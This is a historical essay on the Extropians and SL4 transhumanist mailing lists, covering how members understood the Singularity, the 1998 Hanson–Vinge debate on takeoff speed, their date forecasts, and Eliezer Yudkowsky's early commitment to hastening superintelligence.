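# How belief in the Singularity shaped commitments on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

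## The mailing lists and what their members meant by the Singularity

The Extropians list and SL4 were email discussion lists on which transhumanists argued about the future between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. The philosopher Max More and his associates opened the Extropians list in 1991, and the Singularity was a recurring subject there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, opened SL4 in 2000 to discuss it. Members usually used the term to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which they thought nobody could predict the future.

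Some members concluded that nothing else they could do mattered as much as bringing the Singularity about or making it go well, and they gave it their careers, money and spare time. Others shared the belief but gave little, and some doubted that the Singularity would come at all. Members did much of their arguing in writing, and a good deal of it survives, so it is possible to compare what they believed about the stakes with what they did.

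### How an email list worked

On a 1990s email list, a subscriber sent a message to one address, and a program forwarded it to everyone else on the list. To join the Extropians list, a newcomer sent the program the words "subscribe extropians" and an email address (More 1997, *Extropy Institute information*). Another command returned the names of the current members.

Subscribers to an email list received every message, whereas readers of a web forum open only the discussions they want. One talkative member could therefore fill several hundred mailboxes, and nobody could vote a poor message down. In *META: 328 subscribers - four who post*, Replicant00 (2000) complained that a few people were sending thirty or forty messages a day, most of them "personal quipping". Replicant00 had opened a separate mailbox for the list and was emptying it twice a day. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who belonged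 to both lists, later moved most of his discussion to LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky helped to start in 2009. Readers there could vote on posts and comments, and in *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) added that the threaded display made arguments much easier to follow.

### The Extropians list

According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. More told Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money had started the Institute. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

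The Singularity was one of their many interests. In 1997 More advertised discussion of life extension, smart drugs, encryption, electronic money, artificial intelligence, leaving the planet and abolishing income tax. Nobody had to believe in the Singularity to subscribe. Membership of the Institute cost $30 a year in the United States, though a few members later gave much larger sums. Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher, recalled that the list also drew people who liked futuristic ideas but "were not necessarily joiners". He said the quality of discussion on transhumanist lists varied, but the best of it was far ahead of anything in print.

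Activity on the Extropians list rose and fell sharply. Timothy May, who had been a very active contributor, recalled in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (May, 1996) that for most of 1993 the Extropians posted more each day than the members of Cypherpunks, a busy list about encryption and privacy. When members complained of noise, the list's operators tried ratings for posters and posts, and even quotas on how much each person could write. May thought these measures were worse than the noise. He left by early 1994, for reasons he did not give. That June, Wilson (1994) forwarded *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* to Cypherpunks. It listed 24 messages from 21 people in the reporting period, or about three a day. By January 1996, May had heard from others that the list was getting less than one message a day.

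The list recovered after it opened to the public in the summer of 1996. It had 328 subscribers in March 2000, according to the subject line of a message by Stross (2000), *META: 328 subscribers*. *Extropians By Subject*, an index to the archive for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages, or more than fifty a day. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine had reached several thousand subscribers before it stopped appearing in print, so the list's members were a small and talkative fraction of the people who had encountered the ideas.

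As the list grew, the old complaint returned. In *META: To my fellow Extropians*, Brian Atkins (2001) wrote that newcomers and "trolls" had made one of his favourite lists almost unusable. He had by then helped to found the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky worked for. After technical trouble, the Extropians moved to a new platform as Extropy-chat, which continued after the Extropy Institute's board closed the organisation in 2006 and declared its mission "essentially completed".

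### What "the Singularity" meant

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the central mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and the better machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

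Whether the process explodes depends on how long each round of redesign takes. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes *r* times as long as the one before. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *r*) years when *r* is less than one. If each round takes half as long as the last, any number of rounds fits inside two years. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designer gets better at finding them, *r* exceeds one, the rounds lengthen, and progress keeps slowing. Physical limits would eventually stop the series in either case. Good's argument gives a reason to expect a machine that can improve its own design, but it doesn't establish the value of *r*.

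The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event the name that the lists adopted. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than humans
- large networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
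- biological improvement of the human intellect

He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued for the break by analogy. Animals adapt roughly at the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if's" in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans had left the animals, and they would also speed up the creation of even more intelligent minds. He thought science fiction writers had felt the consequence early, because honest extrapolation now brought them to "an opaque wall across the future".

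He allowed that the Singularity might never happen. Philosophers who doubted that machines could think might be right, or single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. But he argued that if the Singularity could happen, it would, since any country or company that held back would give the advantage to another. He considered human extinction one possible outcome. He also wrote that people were still "the initiators" and had some freedom to set the initial conditions. But he said it might not be clear which nudge was the right one, so readers who accepted his argument had a strong reason to act and little guidance about what to do.

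List members also used the word for ideas that do not depend on Good's mechanism. The oldest is accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quoted the passage and noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches".

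Many members did not keep to that distinction. In *Simplify! A modest proposal*, Molloy (2000) passed on to the Extropians a definition of the Singularity as the "blowup" phase of a million years of growth in information, due in 10 to 140 years. In *Extropianism*, Robert Munafo, a sympathiser who kept web pages on the movement, fitted world population to the formula *C*/(*K* − year), with *K* at about 2027. As the date approaches *K*, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population goes to infinity. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it does not depend on thinking machines. Exponential growth, such as the regular doubling of computer power, never produces one, because the quantity is finite at every date. Munafo also reported that Extropians in the late 1990s expected the Singularity around 2027, and that by 2014 the expected date had moved to about 2045, roughly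 thirty years away in both cases.

The claim that prediction has a limit was also separate, and it can be false even if superhuman minds arrive. In one of the *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, the programmer Hal Finney addressed the common comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. He replied that insects probably understand nothing, which makes them poor evidence about what humans could grasp.

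People switched between senses of "Singularity" without noticing. In the discussion that followed Dai's 2010 message, on a third list that Dai had founded, a newcomer signing as Skeletori argued against the intelligence explosion. He wrote that self-improvement is a search through a vast space by rules of thumb, and that such searches usually show diminishing returns. Another member answered with faster hardware and with uploaded minds running a million times faster than biological ones. Skeletori then agreed with everything, explaining that he now took the word to mean "simply a large acceleration in the pace at which events happen", although nobody had answered his point about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky has sorted talk of the Singularity into three similar schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

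These different meanings gave members different reasons to commit. If the Singularity is the sum of all technological progress, thousands of firms and laboratories are already producing it, and one more programmer or a thousand dollars changes almost nothing. If one self-improving machine could start it, the small group that built that machine first might decide what happened afterwards. If nobody can predict what comes after it, it is hard to tell whether any particular effort helps. Most members who gave a great deal believed that one machine could be enough.

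### Future shock levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels", which ranked people from 0 to 4 by the most extreme technology they could contemplate calmly. The name comes from "future shock", a term for the distress that too much change causes.

| Level | What a person takes in stride | Whom Yudkowsky had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people |
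| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| SL2 | Space exploration, medical immortality | Science fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond the human | Singularitarians |

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers. Its notice, *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, said that readers had found their own level if the levels below it seemed boring and those above it seemed "flaky". The notice described the scale as a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread, and suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale. It also cautioned that no level was "correct".

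List members soon used the levels to describe what fascinated a person. In an October 2000 message, *META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky complained that "just about everyone" was doing this. He had meant the levels to measure what no longer shocked a person, so somebody at SL2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". A later blog post, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, gives a third reading, treating the higher levels as belief in more powerful technology.

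That post makes a good objection to the whole ladder. People who thought carefully about many possible futures would give each technology its own probability. Learning more would change which technologies they expected, but there is no reason it should steadily raise the total. On this account, the levels exist only because people picture one future at a time. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* makes an exception for SL4, which concerns a single technology, superhuman intelligence, and its consequences.

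A scale of composure has room for someone who understands the Singularity perfectly well and is not alarmed by it, but thinks it will not happen. As people came to read the scale as a measure of belief or enthusiasm, that person appeared to be stuck at a lower level.

### SL4 and its readers

Yudkowsky named SL4 after the highest level on his scale, one above the level he had given the Extropians. He had already tried a stricter way of selecting members in April 1999, when he announced a closed list for Singularitarians, by which he meant people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list "the original parent" of the new one and repeated three complaints about it: its members did not discuss enough what to do now, the people talking lacked the resources to do anything, and there were too many low-quality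 posts.

Yudkowsky approved each subscription himself. Applicants were to bring time, brains, influence or money, along with dedication to the Singularity, although he expected to relax the dedication requirement for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, since the movement had plenty of brains and little cash. Subscribers could not discuss philosophy, ethics or "whether a future is desirable in principle", and Yudkowsky sent such questions back to the Extropians. Members of the 1999 list had therefore accepted the goal before they joined, which left them to discuss how to achieve it.

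SL4 was running by March 2000 on onelist, a free host. On 12 March a member forwarded a *Washington Post* story in which Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a small technology firm, replied three weeks later in *washington post article*. He proposed that humanity use, among other things, the kind of technology his firm was developing.

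SL4 was easier to enter than the Singularitarian list, but Yudkowsky still controlled its subject matter. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one and said that advanced topics were preferred to "rehashing the basics". It was the wrong place to ask whether machines could think at all. This selection limits what SL4 can show about persuasion, because many subscribers already took the Singularity seriously when they joined. But it makes the list more useful for studying commitment, since a shared belief alone cannot explain why one person gives up a career for it and another only reads the emails.

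The two lists drew on the same people. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai posted to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002 on a server that belonged to the Extropy Institute. According to SL4's chat page, a dozen or more people would be in the room at any hour, and there was "considerable overlap" with the regulars of the Extropy chat room and of another called "immortal". The page gave the times of scheduled chats in "Singularity Standard Time", which was the time in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky lived.

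SL4 faded as discussion of its subjects moved to blogs and then to LessWrong. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing the list, citing figures to show that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. The few members still reading had mixed reactions to the proposal. Soon the list was receiving almost nothing but spam.

### The surviving record

Anyone can now read most of the members' public posts from after 1996. A searchable website holds about 256,000 Extropians messages from some twenty years. Its maker started with roughly 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors, covering eight years, and later added the Extropy-chat archive. The SL4 archive is also public, but it is awkward to use because each message has its own web page. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) offered to pay someone to put the archive into a single file.

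The first five years of the Extropians list are missing from these collections. The list's rules then barred members from forwarding a message without its author's consent. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, thought this rule had let people speak without worrying that their employers would find out what they said, and he regarded anything of value from those years as "essentially lost". More (1996), in *is there an archive for the extropians?*, confirmed that no archive of those years existed.

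When Yudkowsky learned of this in June 1999, he replied largely in capital letters. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and called the messages source material for future schoolbooks. He was partly joking, but he did believe the list would matter to history. More (1999) replied later that day, telling him to relax because More had kept practically all of it. The early messages therefore still existed at that date, but the public had no access to them. Years later Finney still counted much of the early discussion as lost, and CryptoCoinsNews quoted him blaming a policy of "quasi-secrecy". A second gap, of about a year and a half, separates the main archive of the old list from the start of Extropy-chat.

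Other omissions affect the question of commitment more directly. The archives don't include chat room conversations or private email, in which people could discuss jobs and donations frankly. They also contain no record of what members who only read the lists thought. According to More, the novelist Charles Stross has credited years of reading the Extropians for the ideas in *Accelerando*, and a subscriber could be influenced just as deeply without ever posting. Message counts are therefore a poor measure of commitment, because someone could give money without mentioning it on the lists, or post thousands of messages and give nothing.

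Copies of the archives also contain errors. Messages in the August 2000 folder are dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were set wrong. One copy of the Singularitarian charter, *LIST: Singularitarians*, is missing its web addresses, but another copy has them.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and some archived pages show the later name or web address in messages that members wrote years earlier. The footers of the SL4 archive date its pages to July 2013, a few months after the change, so a bulk replacement at that time probably introduced the later name and address. The Extropians archive dates from November 2002, and its copy of Yudkowsky's chat announcement still has the original address. The later name in an old message is not evidence that someone wrote or revised the message after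 2013.

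## The Extropians debate Vinge's Singularity, September 1998

In the late summer of 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the Extropians to examine the Singularity one claim at a time. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to criticise a single idea properly, so he asked 34 people to comment on the writings of Vernor Vinge, who had named it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could continue the argument on the Extropians list from 6 to 19 September.

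Those who did not send comments included I. J. Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology. Hanson, who took part in the debate, afterwards kept 15 posts from the list discussion. Eight people wrote them, including Hanson, who wrote four. The list's archive holds other messages from the same two weeks, including an argument about what members ought to do.

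None of the thirteen commenters ruled out minds more capable than human ones. Vinge noticed the contrast with his usual audiences, who mostly doubted that a machine could equal a human mind. The novelist David Brin thought a singularity highly likely, partly because he found the alternative "too awful to accept". But several commenters disputed nearly all of Vinge's other claims about the singularity. The commenters' most frequent complaint was about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

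### Whether anyone could foresee what came afterwards

Nick Bostrom separated three ideas in Vinge's writing: extremely fast progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and the impossibility of knowing what would follow. He thought the first two might well happen while the future remained partly predictable. He pointed out that if the outcome were wholly unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well.

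Bostrom proposed a way of predicting that world. He argued that people would create the first superintelligence, so unless they made a serious mistake, it would have the values they gave it and the power to rearrange matter according to those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was created and work out what sort of world would best satisfy each. Bostrom did not expect greater intelligence to correct a strange goal. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, and found this implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

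Hal Finney doubted that insects understood anything, but he used the comparison between insects and humans to conclude that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model of the world, in which a human is a large animal to avoid. That model works, and lice and cockroaches do even better, since they benefit from humans. Finney's conclusion leaves open whether people could predict the things they cared about, such as their own survival.

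Hanson thought the comparison with animals failed for a different reason. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and can follow explanations of minds unlike their own. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that some limits would apply to any intelligence. Special relativity seems to rule out signalling faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution.

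Vinge partly conceded this point. He restated his position, saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still had the intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and that everything beneath it would supply extraordinarily good intuition. Some objected that nothing in the physical world becomes infinite, and he replied that he had never meant that anything would.

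### How sudden it would be

In *Singularity*, a message of 7 September, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied about unknowability and turned to what he considered the central issue, timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might transform the world within a billion years. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson could find no analysis to support Vinge's timing.

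Vinge still based his case for rapid progress on the analogy in his 1993 paper, which compared the arrival of faster minds with the step from animals to humans. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors that do the thinking. He objected that growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of growth.

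Finney defended Vinge, arguing that computers might so far have been too weak to matter but would supply most of the world's combined human and machine brainpower within a few decades. If they could also reason as well as people, he wrote, the world's capacity to solve problems might grow thousands or millions of times over. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered, the doubling time would be perhaps two years. This would be astonishing by the standards of economic history, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge.

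Hanson's written comment had distinguished between raising output once and raising its growth rate, a distinction that ran through all his later messages. Faster or cleverer thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which raises output once but does not by itself make it grow faster afterwards. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and a new tool doubles everyone's productivity, output doubles and then goes on growing by 3 per cent. An explosion needs each gain to make the next one easier, and Hanson thought the opposite was common. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. Engineers had become more capable with computers, but their design tasks had become harder too.

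Max More accepted that human-level AI would arrive at some point but doubted that the changes people expected would follow. He thought speeding up a human-level mind would be easy enough, but cited Vinge's own observation that a very fast dog still can't play chess. A fast human-level mind would also have to wait for its experiments and work with slower people. He didn't think it was obvious that such a mind could soon design a better one, since many human-level minds were already studying cognition and none had managed it. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

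Max More also argued that a superintelligence would be slow to change the world. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to move at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much gain in productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", but allowed that physical change could be quick if full nanotechnology and robotics already existed when the superintelligence appeared.

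### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky was the most persistent defender of a sudden transition. He found 1,500 words too few for his comment and wrote a longer reply. He called More's doubt about the step beyond human level the best objection anyone had raised. Yudkowsky (1998) says in *Singularity Analysis* that trying to answer it also led him to write a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

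He began his answer by claiming that a machine with every human ability would already be far beyond human. It could combine a person's judgement with a computer's speed, like a chess champion who could check a million moves in a fraction of a second. It could also perceive program code as directly as people perceive shapes, so it would be much better than its makers at rewriting its own code, the one task that mattered.

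Yudkowsky then described self-improvement in terms of three quantities. *Power* is the hardware available, *efficiency* is how much intelligence the program gets from that hardware, and *intelligence* is what the program uses to improve its own efficiency. Each gain in intelligence allows a gain in efficiency, which raises intelligence again. If each unit of improvement leads to only half a unit more, the gains add up to two units and the machine stalls. If each unit leads to at least one more, the gains continue until something else stops them. Yudkowsky called the start of these continuing gains the "Transcend Point". He expected a machine to reach it when it understood its own architecture, because it could then invent new abilities instead of only improving old ones. He predicted a stall followed by "a sharp snap upwards", which would start below human level and pass it quickly.

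This reply shows how an explosion could happen and improves on the loose comparison with faster processors, but it does not show that real programs would cross the threshold. Yudkowsky admitted several times in the same document that More could be right. He observed that all humans have roughly similar intelligence, so their level might be a barrier for machines too. He answered that people do not wire their own brains, so evolution's failure to go further is weak evidence about a machine that could redesign itself. If a seed AI, his term for a first self-rewriting program, did get stuck at the human level, he thought it would stay there for ten years at most.

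Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what could count as evidence. Yudkowsky described the history of AI as a few big successes in a "vast wasteland of useless failures", and expected self-improvement to proceed in similar leaps. Hanson replied that if six big insights were most of what mattered, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so most of the knowledge had to lie in many small insights. He added that Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO was one of Yudkowsky's examples, had concluded that most of the big wins had already been found. Hanson also argued that human history showed sudden changes in growth rates but no sudden jumps in level. The first modern humans in Europe, for example, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years.

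When asked which other examples of growing intelligence he would accept as relevant, Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course." He wrote that concrete facts about minds and machines would decide the outcome, and that only someone with technical knowledge could grasp the valid reasons for expecting a fast transition. Hanson said he had enough technical background to follow any reasons Yudkowsky could offer. He asked for precise meanings of "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining", and for a published analysis that an editor had reviewed. Yudkowsky pointed to definitions in his earlier posts, which described a self-sustaining improvement as one that supports further improvement. Hanson had also wanted a reason to expect such improvements at the speed Yudkowsky claimed, which this definition did not provide.

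Hanson had found one explicit calculation on Yudkowsky's website. In it, computers double in speed every two years until they are as capable as people and take over the research. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so computing power reaches infinity four years after the takeover. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without any matching fall in the doubling time, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. He instead expressed confidence that, given computing power equal to a brain's and the help of a "Manhattan Project", he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and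 a year later.

He answered More's point about slow institutions and slow physical change by saying that nanotechnology would let a superintelligence build what it needed without waiting for anyone. He said openly that he took Drexler's word for this, and he had no independent argument. He and More agreed that nanotechnology could remove the delay but disagreed about whether to expect it in time.

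Vinge did little to settle the question of speed. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, had warned members that Vinge's teaching might make him "slow and/or brief". On 16 September Vinge gave odds, which he called foolish. He ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely and no Singularity at all as second most likely. The Singularity might not happen, he thought, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up that day, writing "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

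Two days later, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". The economist finds that it will obey economics, and the programmer finds that intelligence is the source of all power. Yudkowsky included himself in the joke, which fits the debate well because each side had asked for a kind of evidence the other did not accept.

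### What a sudden event asked of people

The dispute over speed had practical consequences. If superintelligence spreads through the economy over decades, people can see what is going wrong and respond, so most of the useful work falls to those alive at the time. If it arrives in days, people have to do nearly all the useful work beforehand. Vinge expected a very fast transition but wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer". He described two countries racing to build military superintelligence and taking bigger risks as the final hours approached, and thought such a race might cause human extinction.

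Yudkowsky held the extreme view of how fast the Singularity would happen. In August 1999, another Extropian said that reaching it meant going through great turmoil. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that the transition would be over "before anyone has time to panic", given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and one badly secured nanotechnology laboratory.

In the September debate, Yudkowsky and a member who posted as den Otter both expected an enormous event that very few people saw coming, but they disagreed about what members should do. Den Otter thought that seeing it early gave transhumanists a head start. He wanted them to watch the relevant technologies, acquire wealth "by any effective means" and set up a research facility to upgrade human beings. He preferred this to a separate AI, which he thought might kill everyone. Yudkowsky called upgrading humans "too damn slow". He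 thought each round of improvement to the human brain would take at least a decade, and he could not count on the world surviving that long. He expected war with nuclear weapons or nanotechnology unless the Singularity came first.

They also disagreed about whether anyone could steer the Singularity. Yudkowsky said that even with a finished seed AI, he could at most choose among possibilities that already existed. He thought the Extropians, even all working together, would "simply slow things down", and he pointed out that they had neither money nor power. Den Otter agreed about the money and considered it the flaw that most deserved attention. He proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would cooperate and upgrade themselves at the same moment, so that nobody got ahead. He thought failure was likely but that he had nothing to lose by trying, the same reasoning that had led him to arrange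 to have his body frozen after death in the hope of revival.

Den Otter, then, saw the high stakes as a reason to raise money and organise, while Yudkowsky saw them as a reason to build AI quickly. Belief in a sudden event could also discourage effort. The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg warned that people who saw the Singularity as all-powerful and inevitable tended to feel helpless. Alexander Chislenko had come to expect gradual change instead of a single moment of transformation, but he still considered it a "historical duty" to create tools for a desirable future, and he invited others to join projects such as his own model of a future economy. Belief in a sudden Singularity added a deadline and the idea that a small group might be enough.

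Yudkowsky's comment presented the Singularity as both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge felt the strong emotional appeal of this combination himself and took that as a reason for care. Many successful ideologies had paired the same two claims whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes both were.

### The dates they expected, and how they fared

Vinge had set his limits of 2005 and 2030 to make his forecast testable, because a forecast of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely. In his symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years.

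*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, gave 2035 as the most common guess for the date of the Singularity and supported it with a calculation. It assumed the brain had 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 connections that could fire 1,000 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁷ bits a second. For the cost of one engineer, a company could buy about 100 personal computers, which together handled about 2 × 10¹² bits a second, so the brain was ahead by a factor of 50,000. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would close the gap in about 32 years.

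Counting from 1998, this gives 2030, so the calculation supports the guess only roughly. The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If the true figure were a thousand times larger, the date would be twenty years later. The calculation also covers only hardware. Chislenko remarked that if people could model a small insect now, a million times more speed and memory would give them "a lot of very fast insects". In a letter published in March 2000, Yudkowsky called the 2035 estimate obsolete because both the trend and the figure for the brain had changed.

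In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted a Singularity in 2021, according to an encyclopedia passage copied into the online discussion *Singularity 2017*. By 1998 he had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he described that year as a target and gave the same range as Vinge for his actual guess. Hanson's estimate was much later. Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that the world economy has a slow mode, in which people's reluctance to wait for returns limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a move to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

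In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *how and why to read drexler on ai* cited a review that ranked Drexler last of the seven.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Period still running |
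| Drexler, 1995 | By 2026: nanotechnology that can assemble products atom by atom, revival of frozen patients, uploaded minds, much of the economy outside the solar system | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Target of 2005, with a guess of 2005 to 2030 | Target missed, period still running |
| Extropian FAQ, about 1998 | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Hanson, 1998 | Fast economic growth from about 2150 | Not yet due |

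The forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, and the least accurate were about physical technology. These errors weaken the case for a sudden transformation more than the case for superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's answer to More depended on nanotechnology, for which he relied on Drexler, and Drexler's timetable proved badly wrong. Yudkowsky's claim about a five-year Manhattan Project can't be tested because he never got such a project.

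Drexler's defenders in the same comments replied that in 1986 he had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade. One added that if his other forecasts came true over the next thirty years, he would have been off by only a factor of two. The critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of those forecasts came true. But a thirty-year error is large for someone deciding how to spend a career, even if the technology eventually arrives.

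Vinge also suggested a sign to watch for, which has held up better than most of the predicted dates. If programmers kept designing large systems piece by piece, he would bet that software failures would hold progress back. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the Singularity was likely. Neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training, have since become the main approach to AI, so by Vinge's test, events have moved towards the Singularity.

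### The same people a quarter of a century later

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 and debated again at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments from 1998 in an anthology of transhumanist writing.

Max More does not appear to have changed his mind about the speed of progress. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" that August, both in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. By contrast, the host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, who met More through the list in the late 1990s, used to find the old timelines unrealistically optimistic, but the AI revolution has made him far more hopeful about rapid progress.

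John Clark, who had asked Hanson in 1998 what would happen if the rate of discovery rose "astronomically", was still posting about the subject in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Clark (2025) shared an essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that "the takeoff has started". Altman added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. His description is closer to the surge More had predicted than to an event that ends before anyone can panic.

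Yudkowsky had cited Drexler as an authority in support of a sudden transformation, but Drexler now argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own drives. According to *how and why to read drexler on ai*, he thinks AI systems will probably help to improve AI, without any one system having to rewrite itself. If he is right, progress could still be very fast, but no small group would decide the outcome by finishing one program first.

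## Yudkowsky makes the Singularity his life's work, 1996–2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned nineteen during the September 1998 debate. He had already spent two years trying to bring the Singularity about. His commitment is unusually well documented because he published his reasons as he went along. Those reasons changed a good deal between 1996 and 2000, but he always concluded that hastening the Singularity was the most important thing he could do with his life. In July 2000 he and two other list members founded an organisation for that purpose.

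### Reading Vinge

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, according to an old encyclopedia biography copied into the online discussion *You appear to be winning this round, so what’s the problem?* The biography also says he did not attend high school and had no formal education in computer science. He grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about scientists with outlandish plans. He wanted to upload his mind into a computer, build his own planet and explore the galaxy.

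Yudkowsky then borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's fiction, from a library. On page 47 he found Vinge's explanation of why nobody could extrapolate past the creation of minds greater than human. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

He wrote this account about two years later and may have remembered the moment as neater than it was, but the dates fit. He remembered publishing an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", a few months after reading Vinge. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it to the Extropians on 18 November 1996, two months after his seventeenth birthday. He thought it would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". In the essay, he wrote that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as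 possible.

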